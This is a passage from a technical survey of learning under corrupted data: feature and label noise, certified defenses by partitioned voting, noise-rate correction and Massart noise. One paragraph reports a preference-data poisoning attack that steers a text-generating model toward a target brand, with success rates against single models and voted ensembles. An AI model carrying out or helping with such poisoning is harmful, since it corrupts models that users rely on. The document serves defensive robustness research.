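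### Repairing values from the rest of the row

Redundant features weaken this attack. Suppose the third feature is always the sum of the first two. If an attacker deletes any one of these values, the learner can compute it from the other two.

The repair strength m (written m_A in the paper) is the smallest number of values an attacker can delete from a row so that the rest no longer determine it. In the example with a sum, m is 2. If ten features are copies of one another, m is 10. If each of ten features is a different mixture of the same two hidden quantities, any two normally determine the row, so m is 9. In that case the error falls from about 10α to about 1.1α. Spreading the changes over many rows then gains the attacker almost nothing, because the attacker has to corrupt nearly all of a row to do any damage.

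False values are harder to repair than missing ones. If the third feature does not equal the sum of the first two, at least one of the three is wrong, but the learner cannot determine which. In general, a row is recoverable if the attacker has replaced fewer than m/2 of its values. With m = 9, the learner can correct up to four false values.

Finding the false values can also take too long, since the problem is NP-hard in general, as Liu and colleagues prove. They give a faster randomized method for cases where the dependencies among features are known, but its error bound is larger by a factor of r/ln r, where r is the number of hidden quantities.

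A learner that does not know these dependencies has to infer them from the damaged table. This is impossible if the attacker can delete an entire column. If the attacker can delete only a limited share of each column, standard methods for filling in missing entries can work. For ten features that depend on two hidden quantities, the theorem covers deletion of up to 12 percent of each column, given enough rows.

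Liu and colleagues tested this approach on five public datasets by hiding the smallest values in each column. On three datasets, filling in the missing values and then averaging always gave a lower error than using column means or medians. On the other two, the error was up to 50 percent lower when few values were missing but became high when many were. Discarding every row with a missing value did worse than using column means or medians.

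In theory, the error of αn is unavoidable if no feature is an exact linear function of the others, however strong the correlations are. This is partly because the error is measured in Mahalanobis distance, which heavily penalizes small departures from a strong correlation. An approximate repair may still be useful in practice.

### Corrupted features in regression

Regression predicts a number, called the response, instead of a class. In sparse regression, only a few of the features matter, and the learner has to find them. One simple way to test a feature is to multiply its value by the response in each row and add up the products. A total far from zero suggests that the feature is relevant.

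Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and 100 features, and an attacker may change ten values in each feature column. The attacker can then make 1,000 changes in total. If every row gets one, a method that looks for a clean subset of rows will not find any. But the sum of products for each feature has only ten corrupted terms, the same number as if the attacker had replaced the features of ten whole rows.

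The learner can therefore drop the ten products with the largest absolute values from each total. If a corrupted product remains, the learner must have dropped a clean one at least as large, so no remaining product can be larger than the largest clean one. This limits how much the corruption can change the total. Yudong Chen, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor used such trimmed totals in 2013 to make standard methods for sparse regression robust to corrupted features.

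Converting corrupted values to corrupted rows also does much less harm once the learner knows which features matter. If five features matter, the attacker's changes to those columns touch at most 50 rows. The learner can ignore the other columns and treat these five as a table with 5 percent corrupted rows.

### An attacker who can only hide values

An attacker who deletes values is weaker than one who replaces them, because every value that remains is true. Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2024) compare the two in *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random*. In the simplest version of their model, the attacker controls a fraction ε of the observations and the rest are visible. No estimator of the mean works once ε reaches one half if the attacker can insert false values, but if the attacker can only hide true ones, the mean of a Gaussian column is still recoverable for any fixed ε below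 1, given enough rows.

Rare, extreme values make this possible. If the attacker controls half of the rows, it can hide at most half of the data at any given value. It can therefore disguise a shift in the mean only where the two possible distributions differ by less than a factor of two. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, they differ by more than that only beyond about 3.5 standard deviations from the center, where the learner finds roughly one row in 2,000. For a shift of 0.1, the learner has to look beyond about seven standard deviations, where it finds roughly one row in 200 billion.

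Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, extend this to many features. To estimate the mean of n features with a total error of at most a standard deviations, a learner with unlimited computing time needs roughly

n · e^(1/a²)

rows, for a fixed ε. The best fast algorithms they found need roughly n^(1/a²), and they prove that several broad families of fast algorithms cannot do much better. At a = 0.5, doubling the number of features doubles the first figure but multiplies the second by 16, if one ignores constants in the exponents. Verchand and colleagues prove this for rows that are either fully visible or fully hidden and then extend it to rows with only some values hidden.

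Linear regression does not have this gap. Even if the attacker chooses which rows to hide based on both the features and the response, a simple and fast method comes close to the lowest possible error.

### Feature errors that depend on the rest of the row

Some errors depend on the clean data, unlike product attribute noise, but are not fully under an attacker's control. A sensor may fail more often in hot weather, or an intruder may be able to trigger errors only in certain records. *Uniform-Distribution Learnability of Noisy Linear Threshold Functions with Restricted Focus of Attention* introduces a model for such cases, called restricted context-sensitive attribute noise. Each feature has several possible flip rates, and the label and a limited set of other values in the row determine which one applies.

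The paper studies this model and three others on the same problem, which is to predict a linear rule slightly better than chance from uniformly distributed inputs. The tolerable corruption rates can therefore be compared across the four models.

| Type of corruption | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|
| Random feature errors at unknown rates | Just under 1/2 for each feature |
| Context-sensitive feature errors | Average rate just under 1/2 for each feature, with further conditions |
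| Wrong labels on cases the attacker chooses | Just under 1/8 of all cases |
| Malicious noise | On the order of 1/√n |

The basic method estimates how strongly each feature correlates with the label and combines these correlations into a prediction. If the attacker gives wrong labels to a fraction η of all cases, the error is at most 1/4 + 2η, plus a small term for sampling error. This bound is below 1/2 as long as η is below 1/8.

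The rates differ so much because these correlations are weak. Under a majority vote over 10,000 features, each feature agrees with the label only about 50.4 percent of the time. Random flips bring this closer to 50 percent but never below it, so the correlation keeps its sign. A malicious attacker can cancel all 10,000 correlations at once by inserting rows in which every feature disagrees with the label, at a rate of about 0.8 percent.

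Context-sensitive errors can have a similar effect. If a feature flips in 2 percent of the rows where it agrees with the label and never in the others, the agreement drops from 50.4 to 49.4 percent. The feature now disagrees with the label more often than it agrees, although it flips in only 1 percent of all rows. The paper's strongest result for this model covers linear rules with a threshold of zero and requires at least one feature known to be relevant and free of noise. The learner also has to use pairs of features, whereas single features are enough for the other three kinds of corruption.

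### Certificates from disjoint sets of rows

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the voting method from the previous section, which trains one classifier on each portion of the rows. The method gives each prediction a certificate, which is a proof that no attack up to a stated size could have changed the prediction. A fixed formula assigns each row to a portion based on the row's own contents. Inserting or deleting a row therefore changes only one portion and at most one vote. Training must also be deterministic, because otherwise an unchanged portion could produce a different classifier.

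In the worst case, a changed vote goes from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the prediction withstands

(v₁ − v₂ − t)/2, rounded down,

insertions or deletions. Here t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner.

Altering an existing row counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting the old row and inserting a new one, which the formula may assign to a different portion. If the attacker can change only labels, the learner can assign rows by their features alone, so each wrong label affects only one portion. The classifiers can then also learn general patterns from the features of all the rows.

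*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that these certificates also cover attacks that plant a hidden trigger in the training data and later add it to a test case, provided the trigger would have no effect on a model trained on clean data.

### Certificates from disjoint sets of features

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, apply the same idea to columns. Each classifier uses all the rows but only its own share of the features. A corrupted feature then affects at most one vote, even if the attacker changes its value in every row. The certificate has the same formula but now gives the number of corrupted features.

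The certificate also covers changes to the test case. If an attacker falsifies a sensor's readings both during training and at test time, this counts as one corrupted feature. The main guarantee assumes that the labels are correct, because all the classifiers train on the same labels and a wrong one can affect every vote.

For example, on a table with 1,000 rows, 50 features and two classes, the row method might train 25 classifiers on 40 rows each, and the feature method might train 25 classifiers on two features each. If both votes come out 18 to 7, five changed votes would leave the winner ahead by 13 to 12, and a sixth would reverse the result, so both certificates have a value of five.

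| Attack on the training table | Row certificate: 5 insertions or deletions | Feature certificate: 5 features |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all the features of two rows | Covered (counts as 4) | Not covered (up to 50 features) |
| Change one feature in all 1,000 rows | Not covered | Covered |
| Change one value in each of six rows, each time in a different feature | Not covered (counts as 12) | Not covered |

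The last attack changes only six of the 50,000 values, but neither certificate covers it. The feature certificate would cover up to 5,000 changed values if they were all in the same five columns.

A run-off can strengthen the certificate when there are more than two classes. Suppose that of 25 classifiers, 11 choose label A, eight choose B and six choose C, and that ties go to A. Changing two votes could put B ahead, so the certificate is only one. In a run-off, every classifier votes again between the top two labels, using the scores it has already computed. If five of the six that chose C rate A above B, A wins by 16 to 9. An attacker would have to change four votes to reverse this result or to push A out of the top two. If most of the classifiers that chose B also rate A above C, the certificate rises to three.

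### Measured certificates

The table shows the median certificate over all test cases, with misclassified cases counted as failures. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs, and the features in both are pixels.

| Dataset | Row insertions or deletions withstood | Accuracy | Corrupted pixels withstood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 509, with 60,000 training rows | 93.4% | 12 of 784 | 87.2% |
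| CIFAR-10 | 9, with 50,000 training rows | 70.2% | 13 of 1,024 | 62.4% |

Levine and Feizi reached the MNIST result with 3,000 classifiers trained on about 20 images each. On average, these classifiers were right half the time, but their vote was right 93 percent of the time. Splitting the data this finely did not work for CIFAR-10, where the images are harder to tell apart. The median certificate was nine with 50 classifiers and fell to five with 250, because 200 images per classifier were too few to train a good one.

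A certificate can never exceed half the number of classifiers, so large certificates require many small portions. The feature method has a similar problem, because classifiers can't learn a pattern that involves two features if they never see both together. For example, if the label is the parity of two features and all combinations are equally likely, neither feature alone helps predict it. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that spreading each classifier's pixels regularly over the whole image helps. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of predictions that were both correct and certified by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with a random split.

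They also tested two tables of ordinary measurements, which are closer to the sensor example. For temperature forecasts with an allowed error of 3°C, the median certificate covered four of 128 features. For house prices with an allowed error of 15 percent, it covered three of 352. The best earlier method covered one feature on each table and protected only against changes to the test case.

### Fewer portions and stronger classifiers

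The vote-margin formula assumes that a single corrupted row can change any classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption for attackers who can change only labels. It calculates how many labels the attacker would have to flip to change each classifier's vote, then finds the fewest flips needed to change the overall result.

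In the example with 25 classifiers and a vote of 18 to 7, an attacker has to change six votes. The vote-margin formula counts one flip per vote, so it certifies the prediction against five flips. If the six least stable classifiers need 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 flips to change their votes, the attacker needs 24 in total, and the prediction withstands 23.

This can make a few large portions better than many small ones. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the median certificate was 219 flipped labels with ten portions and 173 with 1,000. For MNIST, it was 356 with 12 portions and 82 with 1,200. These medians include only correctly classified cases, so they are not comparable with Levine and Feizi's. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single classifiers trained on all the data, which did better than the votes in several comparisons. On CIFAR-10, some of such a classifier's predictions were still certified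 at 1,000 flipped labels, or 2 percent of the training set.

The main calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training is equivalent to a simpler method with a known formula. For ordinary networks, it is an approximation that improves with width. It also does not cover corrupted features.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to models that write text and tests it against attacks too large to certify. The attack manipulated 10 percent of the examples that teach a language model which answers people prefer. With Starbucks as the target and the lower of two randomness settings, it succeeded 24.3 percent of the time against a single model and 1.6 percent against a vote among 20 models. Such a vote can certify robustness to at most ten changed votes, and an attack of this size would normally reach the training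 data of all 20 models. Voting can therefore offer useful protection even where it provides no certificate.

Protection against several kinds of corruption at once is much harder to certify. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another, where an attacker can change both labels and individual links. Splitting the labels and links into more than about ten portions is impractical because each classifier then has too little information. With so few classifiers voting, hardly any predictions were certifiably safe against even one changed label or link.

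## Label errors whose probability depends on the true class

A doctor who reads X-rays may overlook one tumor in five but report a tumor in only one healthy patient in a hundred. The doctor's labels are therefore wrong at different rates in the two classes. The features are correct, and the labels flip at random within each class. Unequal rates can still make a learner select the worse of two classifiers, and more data does not help.

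### Two flip rates

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed the basic model of label noise in 1988. In their model, called class-independent noise or random classification noise, every label flips independently with the same probability, which is below one half. Class-conditional noise has a separate probability for each class. A positive case is mislabeled with probability a, and a negative case with probability b.

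The usual condition is a + b < 1. If the sum is 1, positive and negative cases receive positive labels at the same rate, so the labels carry no information about the true class. If the sum is above 1, reversing every label changes the rates to 1 − a and 1 − b, which add up to less than 1. The learner has to know that the labels need reversing, because the table alone doesn't show it.

### How unequal rates change the ranking

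If a classifier is right about a positive case, it disagrees with the label with probability a. If it is wrong, it disagrees with probability 1 − a. Each mistake on a positive case therefore adds 1 − 2a to the expected number of disagreements, and each mistake on a negative case adds 1 − 2b. Let p be the share of positives, e₊ the share of all cases that are positive and misclassified, and e₋ the share that are negative and misclassified. The expected share of disagreements is

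ap + b(1 − p) + (1 − 2a)e₊ + (1 − 2b)e₋.

The first two terms are the same for every classifier. If a and b are equal, both kinds of mistake have the same weight, so random flips at a single rate never reverse the ranking of classifiers by error. Diochnos points out that this holds even if none of the candidates is perfect.

If a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, mistakes on positives have a weight of 0.2 and mistakes on negatives have a weight of 0.8. In a table with 500 positives and 500 negatives, suppose classifier P misclassifies 60 positives and classifier N misclassifies 20 negatives. On average, P disagrees with 250 + 12 = 262 labels and N with 250 + 16 = 266. Empirical risk minimization with the 0-1 loss therefore tends to select P, although P makes three times as many mistakes as N, and it does so more reliably in a larger table.

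A perfect rule would disagree with only 250 labels. If the candidates include a perfect rule and both rates are below one half, a learner with enough rows finds a good rule without knowing the rates. This follows from the earlier theorem on malicious label-only noise, because an attacker with rate max(a, b) can imitate both rates by leaving some reachable labels correct. Unequal rates below one half cause harm that persists however many rows the learner has only when no candidate is perfect, either because the candidates are too simple or because the features do not fully determine the label.

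### The shifted threshold

Suppose that a share q of the cases with certain feature values are positive. The best prediction for them is "positive" if q is above one half. After the noise, the share with a positive label is

(1 − a)q + b(1 − q) = (1 − a − b)q + b.

A learner that fits the noisy labels well predicts "positive" if this share is above one half, which means

q > (0.5 − b)/(1 − a − b),

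as Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved. With equal rates the threshold stays at 0.5. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1 it rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical test results and 700 of them are ill. On average, 420 of the ill patients and 30 of the healthy ones are labeled ill. Because these 450 patients are fewer than half, the learner predicts "healthy" for all 1,000 and is wrong about 700, whereas predicting "ill" would have been wrong about 300.

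The damage depends on how many cases have q between 0.5 and 0.8. If there are none, both thresholds give the same predictions. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives conditions under which a classifier trained on noisy labels still approaches the best possible accuracy on clean cases. It applies them to nearest-neighbor methods, which predict by a vote among similar training cases, and to support vector machines and linear discriminant analysis.

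### When one rate exceeds one half

The condition a + b < 1 allows one of the rates to exceed one half. Diochnos gives the example of pseudo-labels, which an earlier model assigns to unlabeled data. That model may be wrong more often than right on some part of the data.

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the weight of a mistake on a positive case is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so such mistakes reduce the number of disagreements with the noisy labels. In the table with 500 cases of each class, the perfect rule disagrees with 350 labels on average, while a rule that always predicts "negative" disagrees with only 250. The threshold formula gives 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33, which no probability can exceed, so a learner that fits the noisy labels never predicts "positive", even though a perfect rule is available.

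The labels still distinguish the classes, since 40 percent of positives but only 10 percent of negatives are labeled positive. A learner that knows these rates can use the difference.

### Correcting the loss

Natarajan and colleagues propose two repairs for known rates. The first one replaces the loss with a corrected loss whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label. Write ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ for the original loss of a prediction if the true label is positive or negative, and m₊ and m₋ for the corrected loss on rows labeled positive or negative. A positive case keeps its label with probability 1 − a and a negative case with probability 1 − b, so the corrected loss must satisfy

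(1 − a)m₊ + a·m₋ = ℓ₊,

(1 − b)m₋ + b·m₊ = ℓ₋.

The solution is

m₊ = ((1 − b)ℓ₊ − a·ℓ₋)/(1 − a − b),

m₋ = ((1 − a)ℓ₋ − b·ℓ₊)/(1 − a − b).

For the 0-1 loss with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, this gives the following costs.

| Label in the table | Cost of predicting "positive" | Cost of predicting "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Negative | 1.2 | −0.2 |

If the learner predicts "positive" for a truly positive case, the average cost is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0. If it predicts "negative", the average is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 1. For truly negative cases, the average cost is likewise 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

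The correction makes individual costs larger and more variable, so the learner needs more rows. Natarajan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clean loss of the learned classifier exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

4KR + 2√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

m is the number of rows. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the candidates can fit random labels and normally shrinks as the table grows. K is the steepest slope of the corrected loss, and it is at most 2/(1 − a − b) times the steepest slope of the original loss.

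The second term of this bound is right only if the corrected loss varies by at most 1. In the example it varies from −0.8 to 1.8. If the original loss lies between 0 and 1, the range is

c = (1 + |a − b|)/(1 − a − b),

and the second term should be c times as large.

For a finite class of N rules and the 0-1 loss, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler guarantee. The learner comes within ε of the best candidate with probability at least 1 − δ if it has

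2c² ln(2N/δ)/ε²

rows. For conjunctions of up to ten features, a target of 10 percent and a confidence of 95 percent, this is about 20,000 rows at a = 0.4 and b = 0.1. If a rises to 0.6, it is about 73,000.

A practical learner needs a convex loss, and the correction can destroy convexity because it subtracts part of the original loss. The logistic loss stays convex. It equals ln(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the score h for a positive label and −h for a negative one. Its values for the two labels differ by h, so the correction adds only a linear term, −0.8h for rows labeled positive and +0.2h for rows labeled negative. The squared loss also stays convex, but the hinge loss does not. Natarajan and colleagues show that the learner could then minimize the largest convex function that lies below the total corrected loss, though that function is usually hard to compute.

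### Reweighting the rows

In the table of losses, the loss for a mistake is 2.6 higher than for a correct prediction on a row labeled positive, and 1.4 higher on a row labeled negative. Only the ratio of these two differences affects which classifier has the lowest total loss. For the 0-1 loss, the correction therefore amounts to weighting rows labeled positive differently from rows labeled negative.

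This is the second repair. Natarajan and colleagues give mistakes on rows labeled positive a weight of (1 + a − b)/2 and mistakes on rows labeled negative a weight of (1 − a + b)/2. They prove that

weighted noisy error = ((1 − a − b)/2) × clean error + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every classifier. In the example the weights are 0.65 and 0.35. Above the constant, classifier P has a weighted error of 0.25 × 6 percent = 1.5 percent and classifier N one of 0.5 percent, so the learner now prefers N.

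The weights depend only on the difference a − b. A learner that overestimates both rates by five points still gets the right weights.

Unlike the corrected hinge loss, the weighted hinge loss is convex, so this repair works for ordinary support vector machines. However, the bound is weaker. The learned classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most 2/(1 − a − b) times an increasing function of two quantities: the sampling error, and the gap in weighted loss between the best candidate and the best classifier of any kind. More data reduces only the sampling error.

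A learner can also leave training unchanged and correct the predictions. It estimates the noisy probability of a positive label and predicts "positive" when the estimate is above (1 − a + b)/2, which is 0.35 in the example. This threshold is the noisy probability for a case with q = 0.5. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* develops this approach for problems with more than two classes.

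Natarajan and colleagues tested both repairs on six standard datasets. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the corrected logistic loss reached 84.4 percent accuracy on heart disease data, and the weighted support vector machine reached 57.0 percent. On thyroid data, the weighted machine did better, with 92.5 percent against 80.3 percent. Some of the datasets are poor tests of noise tolerance. The breast cancer data contain 77 positives and 186 negatives, so labeling every row negative is correct for about 71 percent of them, and none of the five methods compared beat this at any noise level.

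They chose the rates or weights by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that did best on held-out rows, whose labels were also noisy. Plain accuracy on noisy labels has the same bias as the original learner and favors equal weights, so cross-validation with this score cannot replace knowing a − b when the rates differ a lot.

### Balanced error

The balanced error is the average of the error rates on positives and negatives. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that class-conditional noise does not change how classifiers rank by balanced error, whatever the noise rates are.

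Let c₊ be the share of rows labeled positive that are truly negative, and c₋ the share of rows labeled negative that are truly positive. If a classifier has an error rate u on true positives and v on true negatives, its error rates on the noisy classes are

(1 − c₊)u + c₊(1 − v) on rows labeled positive,

(1 − c₋)v + c₋(1 − u) on rows labeled negative.

The average of the two is

noisy balanced error = (1 − c₊ − c₋) × clean balanced error + (c₊ + c₋)/2.

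Both u and v end up with the same factor, so the noise compresses the differences between classifiers but never reverses them.

In the example with 500 cases of each class, 350 rows are labeled positive, 50 of them wrongly, and 650 are labeled negative, 200 of them wrongly. The table compares classifiers P and N on three measures.

| Measure | P, clean | N, clean | P, noisy | N, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
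| Overall error | 6% | 2% | 26.2% | 26.6% |
| Balanced error | 6% | 2% | 25.8% | 23.6% |
| Worst-class error | 12% | 4% | 27.1% | 33.5% |

Only the balanced error ranks N first on the noisy labels. The worst-class error is even more misleading here than the overall error. Given c₊ and c₋, a learner can recover the worst-class error by solving the two equations for u and v.

These label errors also don't change how classifiers rank by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Menon and colleagues prove that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only multiples of the balanced error keep this simple relation to their noisy versions under arbitrary contamination.

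To minimize the balanced error on the noisy table, the learner estimates each case's probability of being labeled positive and predicts "positive" if it is above the share of rows labeled positive, here 35 percent. But the balanced error may be the wrong goal. If 75 percent of all cases are truly positive, the classifier with the lowest balanced error predicts "positive" only when q, the probability that a case is truly positive, is above 0.75, which lowers overall accuracy.

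The result for balanced error also depends on using the 0-1 loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) shows that for other losses, the noisy balanced loss contains an extra term that depends on the sum of a prediction's losses under the two labels. If this sum is constant, noise leaves the ranking unchanged. The sum is always 1 for the 0-1 loss, but for the hinge loss it grows with the size of the score. No useful convex loss has a constant sum, because a convex function that meets this condition must be a straight line.

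The methods differ in what the learner has to know.

| Method | Knowledge of the rates |
|---|---|
| 0-1 loss, perfect rule among the candidates, both rates below 1/2 | An upper bound, to choose the number of rows |
| 0-1 loss, no perfect candidate | None if a = b, but the ranking can fail otherwise |
| Corrected loss | Both rates |
| Reweighting or a shifted threshold | The difference a − b |
| Balanced error or AUC | None |
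| Worst-class error | Both rates |

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, extend their approach to further measures of performance.

### Estimating the rates

Under class-independent noise, a perfect rule disagrees with a share of the labels equal to the noise rate. If the candidates include such a rule, the lowest share of disagreements in a large table is a good estimate of the rate. Diochnos describes a procedure by Angluin and Laird that uses this estimate to find a safe upper bound on the rate. It tries bounds of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, drawing a larger table each time, and stops when the lowest share of disagreements is clearly below the current bound. For conjunctions of up to ten features and a true rate of 40 percent, at 95 percent confidence, it stops after at most four rounds and about 47,000 rows.

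With two rates, the lowest share of disagreements gives only the mixture ap + b(1 − p). Menon and colleagues instead use the range of the noisy class probability (1 − a − b)q + b. For cases that are certainly negative it equals b, and for cases that are certainly positive it equals 1 − a. If both kinds of cases exist,

b = the lowest noisy probability,

a = 1 − the highest noisy probability.

In the example, the noisy probabilities range from 10 to 60 percent. Since 35 percent of rows are labeled positive, the learner can also work out that the true share of positives is (0.35 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1), or 50 percent.

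The estimate requires a flexible model, because a linear logistic model can predict probabilities close to 0 or 1 for extreme feature values even when the labels are noisy, which would suggest that there is no noise. Single extreme predictions are also unreliable, so Menon and colleagues suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles of the predictions.

In the experiments, the estimates were good at low noise rates and more scattered at high ones. On a spam dataset with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the classification error was 10.8 percent using the estimated rates and 10.3 percent using the true rates, compared with 6.5 percent without noise.

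If no cases are certain, the data may not determine the error rates. Noisy probabilities between 10 and 60 percent could come from a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and clean probabilities between 0 and 100 percent, or from correct labels and clean probabilities between 10 and 60 percent. Both explanations predict the same tables, but they require different classifiers, because the threshold for the noisy probability is 35 percent under the first and 50 percent under the second. The two classifiers disagree on cases with noisy probabilities between those thresholds, and the learner has to guess which explanation is true.

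Rechecking some labels resolves the ambiguity. If an expert rechecks a random sample and finds 100 true positives, the share of them that had been labeled negative estimates the error rate for positives. If the true rate is 40 percent, this estimate has a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

### One-sided noise

Sometimes only one of the rates is above zero. A hospital database may record a disease only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so a recorded case is always real (b = 0), but many patients without a record also have the disease. Researchers call learning from such data positive-unlabeled learning.

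If 70 percent of ill patients have no recorded diagnosis, a is 0.7, and a learner that treats a missing diagnosis as "healthy" predicts that everyone is healthy. To correct this, the learner should use the shifted threshold and predict "ill" if the probability of a recorded diagnosis is above (1 − 0.7)/2, or 15 percent.

In another version, researchers collect confirmed positives separately and compare them with an unlabeled sample of the whole population. Then c₊ is 0 and c₋ equals the share of positives in the population. Suppose there are 100 confirmed positives and 400 unlabeled people, of whom 100 are positive. Among people who are certainly positive, half are in the confirmed group, so the highest noisy probability is 50 percent. Menon and colleagues' formula for this setting recovers the population share:

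(0.2/0.8) × (0.5/0.5) = 25 percent.

The learner can minimize the balanced error without this number by treating all unlabeled people as negative and using the share of confirmed positives, 20 percent, as its threshold.

### Rare positives, recall and precision

When positives are rare, a classifier can have a low overall error and still miss most of them. A more useful guarantee covers recall, the share of positives the classifier finds, and precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right.

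Label noise distorts both precision and recall when positives are rare, even if the two classes have equal flip rates. If 10,000 rows include 100 positives and both flip rates are 10 percent, then on average 90 positives and 990 negatives are labeled positive. Measured against these labels, a perfect classifier appears to have a precision of 90 percent but a recall of only 90/1,080, or 8.3 percent.

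A learner that knows the rates can correct the counts. The number of true positives in any group of rows is about

(rows labeled positive − b × all rows in the group)/(1 − a − b).

For the whole table, this gives an estimate of (1,080 − 1,000)/0.8 = 100 positives. But the 1,080 has a standard deviation of 30, so the estimate's standard deviation is almost 38. Errors in the assumed rate distort the estimate even more. If the learner assumes 9 percent instead of 10, it estimates about 220 positives.

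The balanced error still ranks classifiers correctly, but the differences between their scores shrink to about 8 percent of their size on clean data, because 92 percent of the rows labeled positive are really negative. The learner would need a very large table to detect such small differences.

Diochnos (2026) reports that he, Keng-Hung Steven Lin and Ting-Hung Yu have a paper in preparation with guarantees of high recall and precision under class-independent noise. The learner may have to establish a lower bound on the noise rate, whereas most earlier results need only an upper bound. This fits the example, where underestimating the rate makes hundreds of wrong labels look like real positives.

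Label noise can also be useful for rare classes. *Learning Imbalanced Data with Beneficial Label Noise* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately flips labels at different rates in the two classes to move a biased decision boundary. In the threshold formula, relabeling 20 percent of the negatives as positives gives a = 0 and b = 0.2. This lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so the classifier predicts the rare positive class more often.

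### Several regions with their own rates

Decatur (1997), in *PAC Learning with Constant-Partition Classification Noise and Applications to Decision Tree Induction*, generalized class-conditional noise by dividing all pairs of a case and its true label into a fixed number of regions, each with its own rate of label flips. Class-conditional noise has two regions, one for each class. If two hospitals label scans and each has its own error rates for healthy and ill patients, there are four regions.

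In principle, noise with a different rate for each class is no harder for fast algorithms than noise with a single rate. Ralaivola, Denis and Magnan proved in *CN = CPCN* (2006) that the same classes of rules are learnable under class-independent and constant-partition noise. *Predicting with Distributions* (2016) uses the two-region version, in which both rates are below one half.

Adding more noise shows why two rates are no obstacle. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, suppose the learner turns a random 23.1 percent of the negative labels into positive ones. This corrects some of the mislabeled positives, so their rate falls from 40 to 30.8 percent. It also spoils some correct negative labels, and the rate for negatives rises from 10 to 30.8 percent. The noise is now class-independent, and any algorithm for such noise can take over. In general, if a is larger than b, the learner has to flip a share

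(a − b)/(1 + a − b)

of the negative labels, which makes both rates equal to a/(1 + a − b). This is below one half whenever a + b < 1, so the method works even if a is above one half.

A learner that does not know a − b can run the algorithm once for each of many candidate values. If both rates are below one half, it can then test the resulting rules on further noisy rows and keep the one that disagrees with the fewest labels, because a nearly perfect rule will have fewer disagreements than the others.

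Kearns showed in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* that algorithms that use statistical queries can also learn despite class-independent label noise. If the noise rates differ by class but are known, the formula for the number of true positives can be used to correct each query's answer. For example, if 200 rows have a certain feature and 80 of them are labeled positive, about (80 − 20)/0.5 = 120 are truly positive.

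### Massart noise

Massart noise gives each case x its own flip probability η(x), up to a limit below one half. It includes class-conditional noise if a perfect rule exists and both flip rates are below one half. A mistake on case x has weight 1 − 2η(x).

All these weights are positive, so a perfect rule still has the fewest expected disagreements. If each label flips with probability at most 40 percent, a rule with error e is expected to disagree with at least 0.2e more of the labels than a perfect rule does. This is the same gap as when every label flips at 40 percent, so empirical risk minimization needs no more rows than it would under that class-independent noise. If no candidate rule is perfect, the weights can reverse the ranking of candidates. The learner cannot correct this by reweighting the two classes, because every case may need its own weight.

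Tsybakov noise relaxes the limit by allowing flip probabilities arbitrarily close to one half, as might occur near the boundary between the classes, provided that cases with such high probabilities are rare. In one version, at most 5 percent of cases have a flip probability above 45 percent, at most 1 percent have one above 49 percent, and so on.

Fast algorithms have much more trouble with Massart noise than with class-independent noise. Diochnos describes a 2019 breakthrough by Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, a fast algorithm that learns linear rules for every distribution of cases. Its error, measured against the noisy labels, is at most slightly above the limit on the flip probabilities. If the limit is 40 percent and almost all labels flip with a probability of only 5 percent, a classifier that meets this guarantee can still be wrong about the true labels of up to 39 percent of cases.

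Stronger guarantees need assumptions about the features. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) assumes that they follow a Gaussian distribution and gives an algorithm that also tests its own assumptions. If they hold, it accepts the data with high probability. If it accepts, its classifier has nearly the lowest possible error, again with high probability. For n features, a limit η and β = 1 − 2η, the number of rows is at most on the order of n raised to the power

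log³(1/(βε)) · log²(1/β)/β²,

times a polynomial in 1/ε. The factor 1/β² in the exponent is 4 for a limit of 25 percent and 100 for a limit of 45 percent, so the bound is impractical for high noise rates.

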